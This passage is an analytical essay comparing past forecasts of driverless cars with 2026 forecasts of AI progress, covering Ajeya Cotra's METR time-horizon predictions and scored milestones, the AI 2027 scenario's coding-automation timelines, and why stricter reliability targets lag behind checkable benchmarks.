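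When Elon Musk forecast a million Tesla robotaxis, he was counting cars that customers had already bought and that a software update could supposedly convert. The cars had the planned hardware, but nobody had shown that they could drive without supervision. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive, and that the first ones would work only in limited areas.

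Formal models did better over short periods. Merkel predicted the last third of Waymo's and Cruise's monthly records fairly well, and Zhao and colleagues came close when they predicted the average distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements in 2018. But the curves fitted to data through 2019 were accurate for about a year and useless after that.

### Cotra's forecast and the seven-month trend

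On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's longest measured time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record at that point was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she says she started from the long-run trend and raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

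By March 5, she thought her January median was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year. Her January forecast was low mostly because it assumed too slow a growth rate. Going from five hours to 24 in 13 months requires a doubling every 5.7 months. With the 4.3-month doubling time that METR published later in January, the forecast would have been about 40 hours.

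According to Faisal's report on METR's latest tests, the newest models can finish tasks of about one work week. The January forecast's median was therefore too low, but the result is near the top of its range. The March guess now looks too high. It was extrapolated from a very imprecise measurement of Opus 4.6, so its weakness was the failure record. METR has also changed its tasks since then, which makes any exact score doubtful.

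Forecasts based on the original seven-month doubling time were further off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised the record to about three hours a year later and eight hours by November 2026, but the reported values were about 12 and 40 hours. At that rate, the record would not have reached 40 hours until early 2028.

The same trend was surprisingly accurate at 80% success. Extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes gives just under 50 minutes a year later, and METR's published figure for Opus 4.6 was just over an hour. This comparison is fragile because METR's 80% estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the model's failures on very short tasks. Still, the 80% results gave forecasters less reason to abandon the old trend than the headline figure did.

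*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would begin to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. METR's November estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### Ten milestones scored in August

Cotra had also named ten tasks in January, two in each of five categories. She gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each category by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for the harder one. She published her scores as of August 13 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

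| | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
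| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a very good text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a publishable paper for a top journal or conference: done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. By mid-August, four were done or probably done. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

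Planning the wedding is the task most like a test of human-level reliability. An agent would have to deal with caterers, guests and a budget for months, and one bad mistake could spoil the day. Cotra expected agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter most on this kind of project. Software could check the proofs in the mathematics paper, and people disputed only whether AI could write up the results well enough.

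Cotra used two AI models to help score the forecasts, and they gave different answers on the birthday party. One rated it likely that an agent had organized such a party without anyone reporting it. Cotra agreed with the other, which rated it unlikely that any agent had done so yet.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The scenario was therefore based on expert judgment and supported by models.

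The scenario's forecasts of full coding automation can't be given a final score yet, but a self-assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. This would be an overestimate of the pace, the opposite of Cotra's error.

One cause was the starting measurement. The AI Futures Project assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, but METR then published a trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for early 2025. The equivalent error in a failure-rate forecast would be to extrapolate from incorrect failure rates.

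FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found that three of the authors moved their forecasts for a superhuman coder to later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because of METR's revised time horizons, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers the superhuman coder a somewhat harder target, so comparing an old forecast for it with a new one for the Automated Coder exaggerates any move toward earlier dates.

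By mid-2026, the authors no longer relied mainly on time horizons, because they couldn't say what horizon an Automated Coder would need and disagreed about how fast the doublings would speed up. They now prefer to forecast from the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that this factor is 2 today, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

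This method still depends heavily on its starting value, the factor that measures how much AI helps programmers now. If that factor is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, the same calculation gives 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the calculation gives 44 months. Better curve fitting can't remove this 31-month gap, because it comes from uncertainty about the starting value.

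The forecasts are now also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a milestone that comes late because a government slowed development won't count as a miss. This is a reasonable way to forecast technology, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because someone will have to judge how much of any delay was political.

### Why cars came late and some agents came early

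The driverless cars arrived years later than forecast, while METR's time horizons and Cotra's mathematics milestones were reached earlier than forecast. This is probably mainly because the targets differed. A company can't open a driverless service with cars that complete half their trips, so meeting the car forecasts required failures to be rare in all the conditions the cars met on the streets. A 50% time horizon requires success on half of a set of test tasks, most of which software can check. Redwood Research also found the longest horizons on easily checked work.

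Agent forecasts with stricter targets look more like the car forecasts. No agent has organized a wedding, and progress toward automating all coding has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Agents may therefore take longer to become reliable at ordinary unsupervised work than their time horizons suggest.

Incentives explain part of the difference too, since car companies were trying to attract investors and Cotra was not. But the growth curves fitted to Waymo's early disengagements also became too optimistic after 2020, and those were not made to attract investors. The pace of testing probably contributed as well, because test cars have to cover real miles, whereas agent developers can run thousands of copies on checkable problems and train on the results.

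These cases can't show how often such forecasts fail in general. People remember the car dates because the companies missed them badly, so these cases leave out companies that kept their promises or never named a date. For the software studies, Ullah and colleagues looked through 2,100 papers and found usable failure data in 19, covering 38 projects. Most companies keep their defect records private, so the published ones may come disproportionately from projects where a model worked.

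Cotra and *AI 2027* are unusual in publishing numerical forecasts and then grading them. Cotra says she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Scoring forecasts before their deadline can reveal errors in only one direction. In March 2026, an agent with a long enough horizon could show that a forecast for December was too low, but no result could yet show that one was too high.
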